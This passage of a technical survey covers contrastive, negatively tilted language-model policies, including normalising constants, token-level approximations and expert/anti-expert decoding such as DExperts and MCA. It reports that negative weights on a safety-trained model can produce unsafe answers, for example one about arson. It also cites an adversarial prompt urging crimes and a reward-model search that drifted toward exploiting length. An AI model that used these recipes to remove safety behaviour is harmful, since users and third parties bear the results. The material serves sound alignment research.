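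The more practical problem is that $Z^-$ can be finite but depend almost entirely on responses nobody has seen. Suppose the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Tilting by $\exp(-\beta r)$ gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean that is lower by $\beta\sigma^2$, or $\beta\sigma$ standard deviations. Half of $Z^-$ then comes from responses with rewards at least that far below the base model's average. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, only about one in 3.5 million of the base model's responses has a reward that low.

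In this situation, a sample average is correct in expectation, but the estimate from any single batch is likely to be far off. In the four-response example at $\beta = 2$, the true value is 168. A batch of 100 base responses has a 90% chance of containing no abusive response, and its average multiplier will then be about 6. If the batch contains exactly one, the average will be about 1,600.

Bounding the reward limits how far $\pi^-$ can move from the base model. If every score lies between 0 and $B$, then every multiplier and $Z^-$ lie between $e^{-\beta B}$ and 1, so $\pi^-(y \mid x) \leq e^{\beta B}\pi_0(y \mid x)$ for every response and the KL divergence from the base model is at most $\beta B$. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for the reward-seeking policy and use it to limit how far training can exploit the reward model.

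The bound limits how much a contrastive policy can raise the probability of rare responses, which is the purpose of the tilt. With $\beta B = 5$, a one-in-a-million failure can reach a probability of at most about 1 in 6,700. Clipping has a similar effect. In the example, raising every score below −3 to −3 cuts the probability of the abusive response from 27% to 1.8% at $\beta = 1$. Anyone who bounds the reward to protect ordinary training may need a larger $\beta_-$ to find the same failures.

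### When the constant cancels

Many uses of $\pi^-$ don't require $Z^-$. For example, the constant cancels in the ratio of the probabilities of two responses to the same prompt, so the ratio depends only on their base probabilities and the difference in their rewards.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model, depends on this cancellation. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, show the steps. Solving the formula for $\pi^+$ for the reward gives

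$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z^+(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the last term drops out. (Their printed version omits the $1/\beta$ in front of $\log Z^+$, which does no harm for the same reason.)

The constant also cancels from self-normalised weights, which let samples from a proposal distribution approximate $\pi^-$. Each response's weight is $\pi_0\exp(-\beta r)$ divided by its probability under the proposal. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights removes any common factor, including the constant.

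That division has to happen separately for each prompt. Suppose two prompts have equally good responses, but the reward model scores every response to the second prompt three points lower. Pooling the raw weights at $\beta = 5$ would make the responses to the second prompt count about 3 million times as much as those to the first.

### When it does not cancel

Comparing prompts requires both the constants and scores that mean the same thing on each prompt. Rewards of 0 and 1 for wrong and right answers meet the second condition. If the base model answers correctly with probability $p$, then

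$$Z^-(x) = 1 - p\,(1 - e^{-\beta})$$

and a larger $Z^-$ means a harder prompt. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) treats $Z^+$ as a signal of difficulty in this setting. Scores learned from comparisons do not support the same reading, since the offset for each prompt is arbitrary.

Estimating the probability of a bad event from samples of $\pi^-$ also requires the constant. Let $A$ be the set of bad responses. Rearranging the definition of $\pi^-$ gives

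$$\Pr_{\pi_0}(A) = Z^-\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^-}\big[\exp(\beta r(x,y))\,\mathbb{1}[y \in A]\big]$$

For the abusive response this is $1.52 \times 0.266 \times e^{-6} \approx 0.001$, which is its probability under the base model. Leaving out $Z^-$ would give 0.00066. With $\beta = 2$, leaving it out would make the answer too small by a factor of 168.

Samples from $\pi^-$ give some information about $Z^-$, because the average of $\exp(\beta r)$ over them estimates $1/Z^-$. But that average depends mostly on ordinary responses, which are rare under $\pi^-$. At $\beta = 1$, the helpful response makes up 5% of the samples but contributes 60% of the average. With a strong tilt, the samples may include no helpful response.

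In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) handle this by sampling at several tilt strengths, so that neighbouring sets of samples overlap. Their formula for the probability of a rare event contains a separate unknown $Z$ for each strength, and each $Z$ depends on all the others, so they solve for all of them together. They demonstrate the method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, by estimating how often it produces text that is very hard to read.

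### From whole responses to tokens

Language models generate one token at a time, so sampling from $\pi^-$ directly would require its next-token probabilities. Define the look-ahead function as the average multiplier over all the ways in which the base model might finish a partial response:

$$\psi_t(y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\exp(-\beta r(x,y)) \mid x, y_{1:t}\big]$$

Before the first token this average covers all responses, so $\psi_0 = Z^-$. After the last token nothing remains to average over, and $\psi_T = \exp(-\beta r)$. The exact next-token rule is

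$$\pi^-(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) = \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\;\frac{\psi_t(y_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{1:t-1})}$$

A token gains probability if choosing it raises the expected multiplier. These probabilities already sum to one, because $\psi_{t-1}$ is the average of $\psi_t$ over the base model's choice of next token. Multiplying the rule over a whole response cancels every intermediate value:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\,\frac{\psi_t}{\psi_{t-1}} = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\frac{\psi_T}{\psi_0} = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(-\beta r(x,y))}{Z^-(x)}$$

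In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) call $\psi_t$ the optimal twist function and train a model to approximate it. Computing $\psi_t$ exactly for the first token requires summing over nearly everything that $Z^-$ sums over.

Suppose each of the four responses is two tokens long. The helpful and rude ones start with token A, which has base probability 0.699, and the vague and abusive ones start with token B, which has base probability 0.301. At $\beta = 1$ the look-ahead values are 1.16 for A and 2.34 for B. The rule multiplies B's probability by $2.34/1.52 \approx 1.54$, which raises it to 0.464. After B, the abusive response has a base probability of 0.0033, which the rule multiplies by $403.4/2.34$ to get 0.574. The product, $0.464 \times 0.574 = 0.266$, matches the probability the abusive response gets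 when whole responses are reweighted directly.

### Why a softmax over adjusted scores falls short

A method that needs less computation scores each possible next token, subtracts $\beta$ times that score from the token's log-probability and applies a softmax. The softmax sums only over the vocabulary. For example, *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its normaliser as tractable because it requires no sum over whole sequences. The resulting policy depends on how the method scores an unfinished response.

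One possibility is to use the reward model itself. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give partial ones any score whatever. In their extreme case it scores every partial response zero, so the method follows the base model until the last token. Another possibility is the expected reward of the finished response. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, describe several methods that put this quantity in the exponent to make text safer, and reversing the sign gives a contrastive version. In the two-token example, neither choice reproduces $\pi^-$:

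| Response | Exact π⁻ | Partial responses score zero | Partial responses get their expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.054 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| Vague | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.276 |
| Rude | 0.482 | 0.629 | 0.317 |
| Abusive | 0.266 | 0.173 | 0.372 |

Using zero scores makes the abusive response too rare, because the first token's probability doesn't reflect the danger that follows B. Using expected rewards makes it too common. Most continuations of A are helpful, so the expected reward after A is 1.43, and this high average gives A too little weight. The exact rule averages the multipliers instead of the rewards, which gives much more weight to the rude response that sometimes follows A.

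Both failures occur because applying a softmax at every step divides each response's weight by a product of normalisers that depend on the tokens chosen so far, whereas $\pi^-$ divides every weight by the same $Z^-$. In the zero-score column, the softmaxes divide the weights of responses that start with A by 1.16 and those of responses that start with B by 2.34.

The same difference appears in research on making models favour their own most probable answers. This research tries to sample from the power distribution, proportional to $\pi_0^\alpha$ with $\alpha > 1$, which is a reward-seeking policy whose reward is the response's log-probability. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that raising each token's probability to the power $\alpha$ does not sample from this distribution. Suppose a response can start with token A, which leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, or token B,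 which leads to ten answers with probability 0.06 each. At $\alpha = 2$, the token-by-token method picks A 31% of the time, but A's probability under the power distribution is 82%. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) points out that the exact rule for choosing each token needs sums over all future completions in both numerator and denominator. According to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), the samplers proposed for the power distribution do not reproduce it accurately with realistic amounts of computation.

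A policy that differs from the exact one may still be useful. Rashid and colleagues train a reward model on partial responses and apply the softmax to its scores. They prove that the resulting policy does not match any single reward-seeking policy, but on a summarisation task it still averaged a reward of 2.36, against 2.41 for PPO and 1.57 for an earlier method that used a reward model trained on complete responses. These methods were designed to increase reward. For a contrastive policy, missing the rare continuations with very large multipliers would probably matter more, since they can make up most of $Z^-$.

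Large tilt strengths also magnify errors in the partial scores. Einbinder and colleagues show that if the estimated expected reward is wrong by at most $\eta$, up to $\tanh(\beta\eta/2)$ of the next-token probability can be on the wrong tokens. For an error of 0.1, this bound is 24% at $\beta = 5$ and 91% at $\beta = 30$.

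## What combining two policies from one reward model can add

One way to use both policies is to start from the base model, multiply each response's probability by the ratio of its probabilities under $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, and normalise:

$$\pi_\gamma(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

This combination is log-linear because its logarithm is $\log\pi_0 + \gamma\log\pi^+ - \gamma\log\pi^-$ plus a constant. The exponent $\gamma$ sets the strength of the contrast.

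If both policies are exact and come from the same reward model with the same $\beta$, the combination adds nothing that a larger $\beta$ would not. Substituting the two formulas gives

$$\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-} = \frac{\pi_0\exp(\beta r)}{Z^+}\cdot\frac{Z^-}{\pi_0\exp(-\beta r)} = \frac{Z^-}{Z^+}\exp(2\beta r)$$

The fraction $Z^-/Z^+$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so normalising removes it:

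$$\pi_\gamma(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(2\gamma\beta r(x,y))$$

That is the reward-seeking policy with tilt strength $2\gamma\beta$, which equals $\pi^+$ when $\gamma = 1/2$. In the four-response example with $\gamma = \beta = 1$, the probability of the abusive response drops from about 1 in 1.9 million under $\pi^+$ to about 1 in 5.4 billion, the same as under a single policy with $\beta = 2$. If the two tilt strengths differ, the result is still a reward-seeking policy, with strength $\gamma(\beta_+ + \beta_-)$.

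The base model has to stay in the formula as a separate factor. The ratio $\pi^+/\pi^-$ alone is proportional to $\exp(2\beta r)$, so samples from it would again be nearly all gibberish.

A stronger tilt doesn't require a contrastive policy either. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that $\pi_0(\pi^+/\pi_0)^\lambda$ is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(\lambda\beta r)$, so $\lambda = 2$ gives the same policy as $\gamma = 1$. On a summarisation task, their token-by-token approximation of this formula performed similarly to models retrained at the corresponding KL penalties, even for $\lambda$ between 2 and 10. Very strong tilts reduced coherence in another experiment, where a chat model at $\lambda = 10$ began to run its words together while refusing to explain credit card forgery.

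### Dividing by the contrastive policy alone

Another option is to leave out $\pi^+$ and divide the base model by $\pi^-$:

$$\frac{\pi_0^{1+a}}{(\pi^-)^a} \propto \frac{\pi_0^{1+a}}{\pi_0^a\exp(-a\beta r)} = \pi_0\exp(a\beta r)$$

At $a = 1$ this is $\pi^+$, so the base model and an exact contrastive policy together determine the reward-seeking policy. Similarly, the base model and an exact reward-seeking policy determine the contrastive policy, since $\pi_0^2/\pi^+$ is proportional to $\pi^-$.

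In an experiment close to the reverse case, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combined a model trained to be helpful with one trained to be safe, using exponents that add up to one. Raising the helpful model's exponent from 1 to 5 and lowering the safe model's from 0 to −4 reduced the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88, and the combined model answered a question about arson fluently. They conclude that nobody needs to train an unsafe model to get unsafe outputs this way, because safety training already supplies the information.

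The division works only for a tilted $\pi^-$. A threshold $\pi^-$ assigns ordinary responses zero probability, so dividing by it would give them infinite weight.

### Why not subtract the probabilities?

Subtracting the probabilities themselves need not give a probability distribution. The quantity $(1+a)\pi^+ - a\pi^-$ adds up to one over all responses, but individual values can be negative or greater than one. With $a = 1$ in the four-response example, the helpful response gets 1.81, the vague one −0.07, the rude one −0.48 and the abusive one −0.27.

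Setting the negative values to zero and normalising would leave only the helpful response, even though the vague one is fine. Keeping every value non-negative would require $a$ below about two millionths, because the abusive response is so much rarer under $\pi^+$ than under $\pi^-$. Subtracting logarithms avoids negative values, since exponentiating the result always gives a positive number. But when the policies are approximate, $\pi^-$ may wrongly assign a response almost no probability, and dividing by that probability greatly increases the response's weight.

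### The ratio as a reward

The same algebra allows researchers to recover a reward from two models. Up to a constant for each prompt, $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$ is $2\beta r$.

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, use this to analyse their training method, C3PO. Given a piece of feedback such as "don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", C3PO samples a response from the original model, has the same model revise it to follow the feedback, and labels the revision as preferred. They consider the general case in which the preferred response always comes from one policy and the rejected response from another. By Bayes' rule, given two responses $y$ and $y'$, the probability that $y$ is the preferred one is

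$$\frac{\pi^+(y)\,\pi^-(y')}{\pi^+(y)\,\pi^-(y') + \pi^+(y')\,\pi^-(y)}$$

This is a Bradley-Terry model with reward $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$. The optimal policy for that reward is the log-linear combination, where $\gamma$ is one over the penalty coefficient. In a simulation with 100 actions and 100 million pairs, the learned reward matched the formula.

C3PO's two policies are a model with and without a revision prompt, so their ratio contains new information about the feedback. Pairs drawn from an exact $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ would add no new information, because they would reproduce the original preferences with every reward doubled. In the four-response example, when a pair consists of the helpful and vague responses, the helpful one is labelled as preferred 98% of the time, compared with the 88% that the original reward gap of two points implies.

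### Two reward models

The redundancy proof assumes a single reward model. Suppose instead that $\pi^+$ favours high scores for quality, $q$, and $\pi^-$ favours low scores for safety, $s$. The combination is then

$$\pi_0\left(\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}\right)^\gamma \propto \pi_0\exp\big(\gamma\beta(q + s)\big)$$

A detailed answer to a dangerous question might score 3 on quality and −4 on safety, while a refusal scores zero on both. If the base model gives them equal probability, at $\beta = \gamma = 1$ the quality policy makes the dangerous answer about 20 times as likely as the refusal, while the combined policy makes the refusal about 2.7 times as likely as the dangerous answer.

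However, the gain comes from the second reward model, and training a single policy on $q + s$ would give the same result. Keeping the policies separate only lets developers change the balance without retraining. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that a product of policies with weights that add up to one is optimal for the weighted sum of their rewards. When they combined models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the product did better than averaging the models' parameters, but it was worse than retraining at balancing harmlessness and humour.

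They also bound the loss when the policies are inexact. If each policy's log-probabilities are within $L$ of the exact values, and no policy is further than $C$ from the base model in KL divergence, the product falls short of the optimum by at most $2e^C L$. The factor $e^C$ makes this bound loose for policies far from the base model. Their setup uses non-negative weights, and negative weights magnify errors. With exponents of 5 and −4, errors of up to $L$ in each policy can add up to $9L$ in the combination.

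### A small model steering a large one

A contrastive policy can also come from a smaller model than the one it steers. Let $\pi_L$ be a large base model and let $\pi_S^+$ and $\pi_S^-$ be tilted versions of a small one. The small base model cancels in their ratio, so

$$\pi_L\left(\frac{\pi_S^+}{\pi_S^-}\right)^\gamma \propto \pi_L\exp(2\gamma\beta r)$$

This is again only a reward-seeking policy, but it is a policy for the large model, obtained without training that model. This could avoid a considerable amount of training, and several working decoding systems rely on the method.

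Dividing by the small contrastive policy alone would not have this effect, because it leaves a factor of $\pi_S^{-a}$. This factor penalises any text to which the small base model assigns high probability, including ordinary good text. To cancel it, the small base model has to appear in the numerator, as in $\pi_L(\pi_S/\pi_S^-)^a$.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses a similar contrast to produce training data. It generates text from small models of three billion parameters, favouring tokens that preference training made more likely, and trains models of seven and eight billion parameters on that text. A separate reward model scored samples generated with a strong contrast higher than ordinary samples from the preference-trained small model. The method also excludes any token much less likely than the top candidate, which limits the errors caused by dividing by tiny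 probabilities.

### Errors that differ

Trained policies are approximations, and two of them may have different errors. If their log-probabilities are off by $\varepsilon^+$ and $\varepsilon^-$, the log-ratio is $2\beta r + \varepsilon^+ - \varepsilon^-$, plus a constant, so errors that the policies share cancel.

Adding a second policy built from the same reward model can't correct the reward model's errors. If the reward model scores a response too high by $\delta$, then $\pi^+$ favours the response too much and $\pi^-$ favours it too little, so the log-ratio is off by $2\beta\delta$.

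*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) corrects an image generator by steering it away from a weaker version trained on the same task, on the theory that the weaker model makes similar but larger errors. If those errors are exactly twice as large, subtracting the difference between the two models once from the stronger model's output removes its error. When the researchers artificially corrupted a generator and used a more heavily corrupted copy as the guide, they recovered the original image quality.

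Whether a guide helps depends partly on how well its errors match those of the model it guides. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) reported that a guide corrupted by dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) did not help a model corrupted by input noise. Guidance has also proved harder in language. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) tested early checkpoints as guides for language models that generate text by gradually removing noise, and only checkpoints saved before a certain point in training worked.

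A contrastive policy is a doubtful candidate for this kind of correction, because it pursues the opposite goal instead of doing the same task less well. It is more likely to help by being accurate where $\pi^+$ is not. Suppose ordinary training in the four-response example never sampled the abusive response and left it at 1 in 1,000, but got the other probabilities right. With $\beta = 1$ and a total tilt of 2 in each combination, the results are:

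| Policy | Probability of the abusive response |
|---|---|
| Flawed π⁺ alone | 1 in 1,000 |
| Flawed π⁺ contrasted with π₀ | about 1 in 1,500 |
| Flawed π⁺ contrasted with exact π⁻ | about 1 in 2.8 million |
| Flawed π⁺ contrasted with a π⁻ that also missed the failure | about 1 in 7,800 |

Contrasting with the base model barely helps, since the flawed policy and the base model assign similar probabilities to the abusive response. An exact $\pi^-$ supplies the information that both lack. Most of the benefit disappears if the contrastive model also leaves the response's probability at 1 in 1,000, as in the last row. So the second policy helps here only if its training found failures that the first policy's training missed.

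The redundancy proof also covers only the final distributions, not how a model learns them. Samples from $\pi^-$ can therefore still help during training by supplying rare failures that ordinary sampling misses, and RePULSe uses them this way.

### Policies that are not exponential tilts

The redundancy proof also assumes that each policy is an exponential tilt of the base model. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, study a case where neither policy is such a tilt and contrasting them is not redundant.

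Their policies choose robot actions, and they train on each action's advantage, an estimate of how much better it is than the policy's average in the same situation. A conditional policy takes a requested advantage $y$ as an extra input. If the training labels equal the true advantage $A$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the ideal conditional policy is the reference policy times

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(y - A)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

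This favours actions whose advantage is close to $y$ and penalises better ones. With $y = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, an action with advantage 4 gets a multiplier of only 0.14. Dividing the policy for a high request $y_+$ by the policy for a low request $y_-$ cancels the squared term in $A$ and leaves

$$\exp\left(\frac{(y_+ - y_-)\,A}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

up to a constant. Multiplying the reference policy by this ratio, raised to a suitable power, gives the optimal KL-regularised policy. Contrasting a single conditional policy with the reference would leave the squared term in place.

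Zhou and Levine's theorem covers any label distribution of the form $h(y)\exp(T(y)A - F(A))$, which includes the Gaussian. The combined policy favours high advantages only if $T(y_+) > T(y_-)$. The theorem also assumes that the conditional policies are exact, but policies from ordinary training largely ignored the requested advantage until Zhou and Levine changed the method. The theorem holds for finished actions, and they use it as an approximation at the intermediate steps by which the model turns noise into an action.

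On 20 simulated tasks, contrasting the two policies worked about as well as simpler ways of sampling from the same trained policy. It did significantly better on six other tasks, whose training data came from near-expert demonstrations. None of the experiments involved language models. The optimal policy is still an ordinary reward-seeking policy.

### The identity fails token by token

These identities are about whole responses (or finished actions). Applying the log-linear combination to each token's probabilities gives a different policy, even if $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are both exact.

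Take four equally likely responses of two tokens each. Two start with "a" and have rewards of +3 and −3, and two start with "b" and have rewards of 0. With $\beta = \gamma = 1$:

| Response | Reward | π⁺ | π⁻ | Contrast at each token | Contrast over whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a", good ending | 3 | 0.907 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.995 |
| "a", bad ending | −3 | 0.002 | 0.907 | 0.000003 | 0.000006 |
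| "b", either ending (each) | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.250 | 0.0025 |

Both policies start with "a" about 91% of the time, $\pi^+$ because it can lead to the best response and $\pi^-$ because it can lead to the worst. Their ratio for the first token is therefore one, so the token-level contrast leaves the probability of "a" at the base model's 50%, whereas the whole-response formula raises it to about 99.5%.

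The token-level contrast avoids the bad ending, but its average reward is only 1.5, compared with 2.7 from sampling $\pi^+$ alone, so adding the contrastive policy makes things worse in this example. Contrasting $\pi^+$ with the base model, as Liu and colleagues do, works much better here. At $\lambda = 2$, the token-level version picks "a" 99.0% of the time and averages 2.97, close to the exact 2.99.

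The look-ahead averages cause this. After "a", $\pi^+$ uses the average of $\exp(\beta r)$ and $\pi^-$ uses the average of $\exp(-\beta r)$. Both averages are 10.07, so they cancel. The exact combination requires the average of $\exp(2\beta r)$, which is 201.7 after "a" and 1 after "b".

An approximation for small $\beta$ shows what the cancellation loses. If the endings after a token have mean reward $m$ and variance $v$, then

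$$\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}] - \log\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta r}] \approx \left(\beta m + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 v\right) - \left(-\beta m + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 v\right) = 2\beta m$$

whereas $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{2\beta r}] \approx 2\beta m + 2\beta^2 v$. The exact rule gives credit for variance, because a policy that can choose its ending benefits from having both good and bad ones available. The token-level contrast ignores variance and compares openings by their average reward, which is zero for both "a" and "b".

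The mismatch also appears in the product of the per-step normalisers, as it does with the softmax over adjusted scores. In this example, that product is 201.7 for responses that start with "a" and 1 for those that start with "b".

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured a similar discrepancy with a real model, though they multiplied two distributions instead of dividing them. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for completions that were likely under both. The token-level product gave too high a score to generic completions such as "a great guy" and too low a score to "Carl Sagan". The whole-response product had a correlation of 0.958 with the completion's probability after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is", while the token-level product had a correlation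 of only 0.090.

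## Combining the policies while text is generated

Developers can combine policies while a model generates text, without changing any of its weights. At each step they run three models on the same text: the base model, an expert that favours desired text and an anti-expert that favours undesired text. Each model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The combined system takes the base model's logits $z_t$, adds $\alpha$ times the difference between the expert's logits $z_t^+$ and the anti-expert's logits $z_t^-$, and applies one softmax to the result:

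$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^+ - z_t^-)\big)$$

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) proposed this rule in *DEXPERTS*. It multiplies each token's base probability by $(\pi^+/\pi^-)^\alpha$, so $\alpha$ sets the strength of the tilt for single tokens, as $\gamma$ does for whole responses. If both policies were exact and came from one reward model, combining them would only strengthen the tilt, so any further benefit depends on where the expert $\pi^+$ and the anti-expert $\pi^-$ come from.

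### Why subtraction needs a cut-off

The ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous without meaning anything. Suppose the text so far is "You are such a" and $\alpha = 2$. The last row of this invented example is a stray word fragment that makes no sense in this position:

| Next token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Squared ratio | Result without cut-off | Result with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
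| star | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.042 | 0.550 |
| joy | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 12.25 | 0.034 | 0.449 |
| fool | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| fragment | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁸ | 0.924 | 0 |

The fragment is 10,000 times as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert, but both probabilities are negligible and the gap is probably noise. Squaring that ratio makes the fragment the most likely token. The contrast has suppressed the insult, but the system would still produce nonsense 92% of the time.

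A plausibility cut-off removes unlikely tokens before the contrast can promote them. Liu and colleagues keep only the base model's nucleus, the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the example, "star" and "joy" add up to only 0.8, so the nucleus also includes "fool" but excludes the fragment.

Another version keeps a token only if its probability exceeds a set fraction of the top candidate's. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, use this version with a fraction of 0.1 and credit it to the 2023 paper on contrastive decoding, the method that subtracts a weaker "amateur" model. They apply it to the expert's probabilities. In the example, this would set the threshold at 0.06 and remove "fool" too. The threshold adapts to how certain the model is. If the top token has probability 0.9, the rule keeps almost no other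 tokens, but if it has probability 0.05, the rule keeps any token above 0.005.

Either cut-off also limits the contrast to choosing among tokens that are already likely. If all of those tokens continue a harmful answer, the system can only pick the least bad one.

### An anti-expert trained on toxic comments

Liu and colleagues called their system DExperts and tested it mainly on GPT-2 Large, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They made the expert and anti-expert by further training other copies of GPT-2 on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The anti-expert learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half the raters had called toxic, and the expert learned from about 1.4 million that no rater had called toxic.

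This anti-expert imitates text that people posted online and is not a contrastive policy built from a reward model. It may therefore miss failures typical of the base model and include others that the base model would hardly ever produce. It also has no adjustable tilt strength, since a comment either counts as toxic or does not.

The main test used $\alpha = 2$ and 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scored toxicity. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

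| System | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 Large trained further on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi, an earlier decoding method | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| Base model and anti-expert | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| Base model, expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Most of the reduction comes from the anti-expert, but using it without the expert doubled the perplexity and made the continuations less varied. An exact contrastive policy would not need a separate expert, but this anti-expert differs from the base model in style as well as in toxicity, so dividing by it also penalises anything that resembles an online comment. The expert was also trained on comments, so including it cancels much of that penalty. Liu and colleagues give essentially this reason for training an expert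 on the same kind of text.

The expert mattered more when they steered sentiment. They trained on film reviews and measured how often GPT-2 Large continued a prompt positively. On neutral prompts, the full system raised the figure from 50% to 94%, and the anti-expert alone raised it to 61%. On prompts for which all 25 continuations had been negative, the full system raised it to 36% and the anti-expert alone to 4%. The anti-expert runs used a weaker $\alpha$, 2 instead of 3.2, which may account for some of the gap. Still, steering away from negative text evidently often doesn't make the text positive.

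The method reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level after three minutes of training on one GPU, using only about 650 toxic comments. It also cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1% on GPT-3 Ada, a model available only through an interface that returned the 100 most likely tokens.

The classifier may make these results look better than they are. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such tools overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority groups, so they also asked crowdworkers to compare pairs of continuations. The crowdworkers found DExperts and GPT-2 equally fluent, and judged DExperts less toxic only 10% more often than the reverse. This gap is much smaller than the one in the table, partly because the table counts the worst of 25 continuations, while the crowdworkers saw randomly chosen ones.

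### Prompts built from high- and low-reward responses

Fu and colleagues use a reward model to build the negative side and train no new language model. Their method, multi-objective contrastive alignment (MCA), runs one model with two different prompts. An expert prompt asks for the kind of response that scores high, and an adversarial prompt asks for the kind that scores low. They build the prompts for each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as follows:

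1. Sample a small pool of responses to a query and score them with the reward model.
2. Show a language model the better half of the pool and ask for another response like them, then do the same with the worse half.
3. Score the new responses, keep the best and worst of the enlarged pool, and repeat.
4. Take the queries with the widest range of scores, and ask a strong language model to write instructions that would encourage the best responses and others that would encourage the worst.

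According to the appendix to the paper's 2024 preprint, the pools held four responses, and two queries were enough to write the instructions. For a question about investing in a 401(k) retirement plan, the best helpfulness score rose from 3.44 to 6.54 over the rounds, while the worst ended at −0.51. The search stopped after three rounds because the scores had begun to correlate with response length, a sign that it was exploiting the reward model. One adversarial prompt covered helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together, with instructions to give minimal answers in a monotone voice that encourage the user to commit crimes.

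The adversarial prompt only roughly approximates $\pi^-$. It describes a few traits of low-scoring responses, and the model's tendencies determine the rest, so the resulting probabilities aren't guaranteed to follow $\exp(-\beta r)$.

The token rule also differs from that of DExperts. For a single objective, MCA samples in proportion to $\pi^+/\pi^-$, with no separate base model, and relies on the cut-off to keep the text fluent. This can go wrong on easy tokens. Suppose the correct next token has probability 0.90 under the expert prompt and 0.95 under the adversarial one, and a poor alternative has 0.10 and 0.05. Both tokens pass the cut-off, and the poor one gets 68% of the probability.

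For several objectives, MCA takes a weighted average of the ratios, whereas optimising a weighted sum of rewards would require a product. With an average, a large gain on one objective can outweigh a serious loss on another. For example, if a token's ratio is 10 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, and the weights are equal, the average is 5.05. The token is then about five times as likely as one with a ratio of 1 on both. Under the product, the two would be equally likely.

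Fu and colleagues tested MCA on two text models, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7b, with two sets of human preference data. The table gives average scores from reward models on the HH-RLHF data, each from steering towards that objective alone:

| Model | Helpfulness, before → after | Harmlessness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.43 → 1.76 | −0.53 → −0.20 |
| Phi-2 after PPO | 1.85 → 1.95 | −0.41 → 0.15 |
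| Llama-2-7b | 0.47 → 1.03 | −0.17 → −0.03 |
| Llama-2-7b after PPO | 2.68 → 2.86 | 2.77 → 2.80 |

The gains were smallest for the model that PPO had already improved most. On the other dataset, SafeRLHF, MCA barely changed Llama-2-7b's harmlessness (from −0.55 to −0.56) and lowered the helpfulness of the PPO version from 2.18 to 2.05.

Removing the adversarial prompts and averaging only the expert prompts gave worse trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness throughout. This supports using a contrast, but it doesn't show that the contrast must be with low-reward text, because contrasting the expert prompt with the unprompted model might have worked as well. The scores also come from reward models that correctly identified which of two responses people preferred only 73% to 78% of the time, and a method that searches for high scores may exploit their errors.

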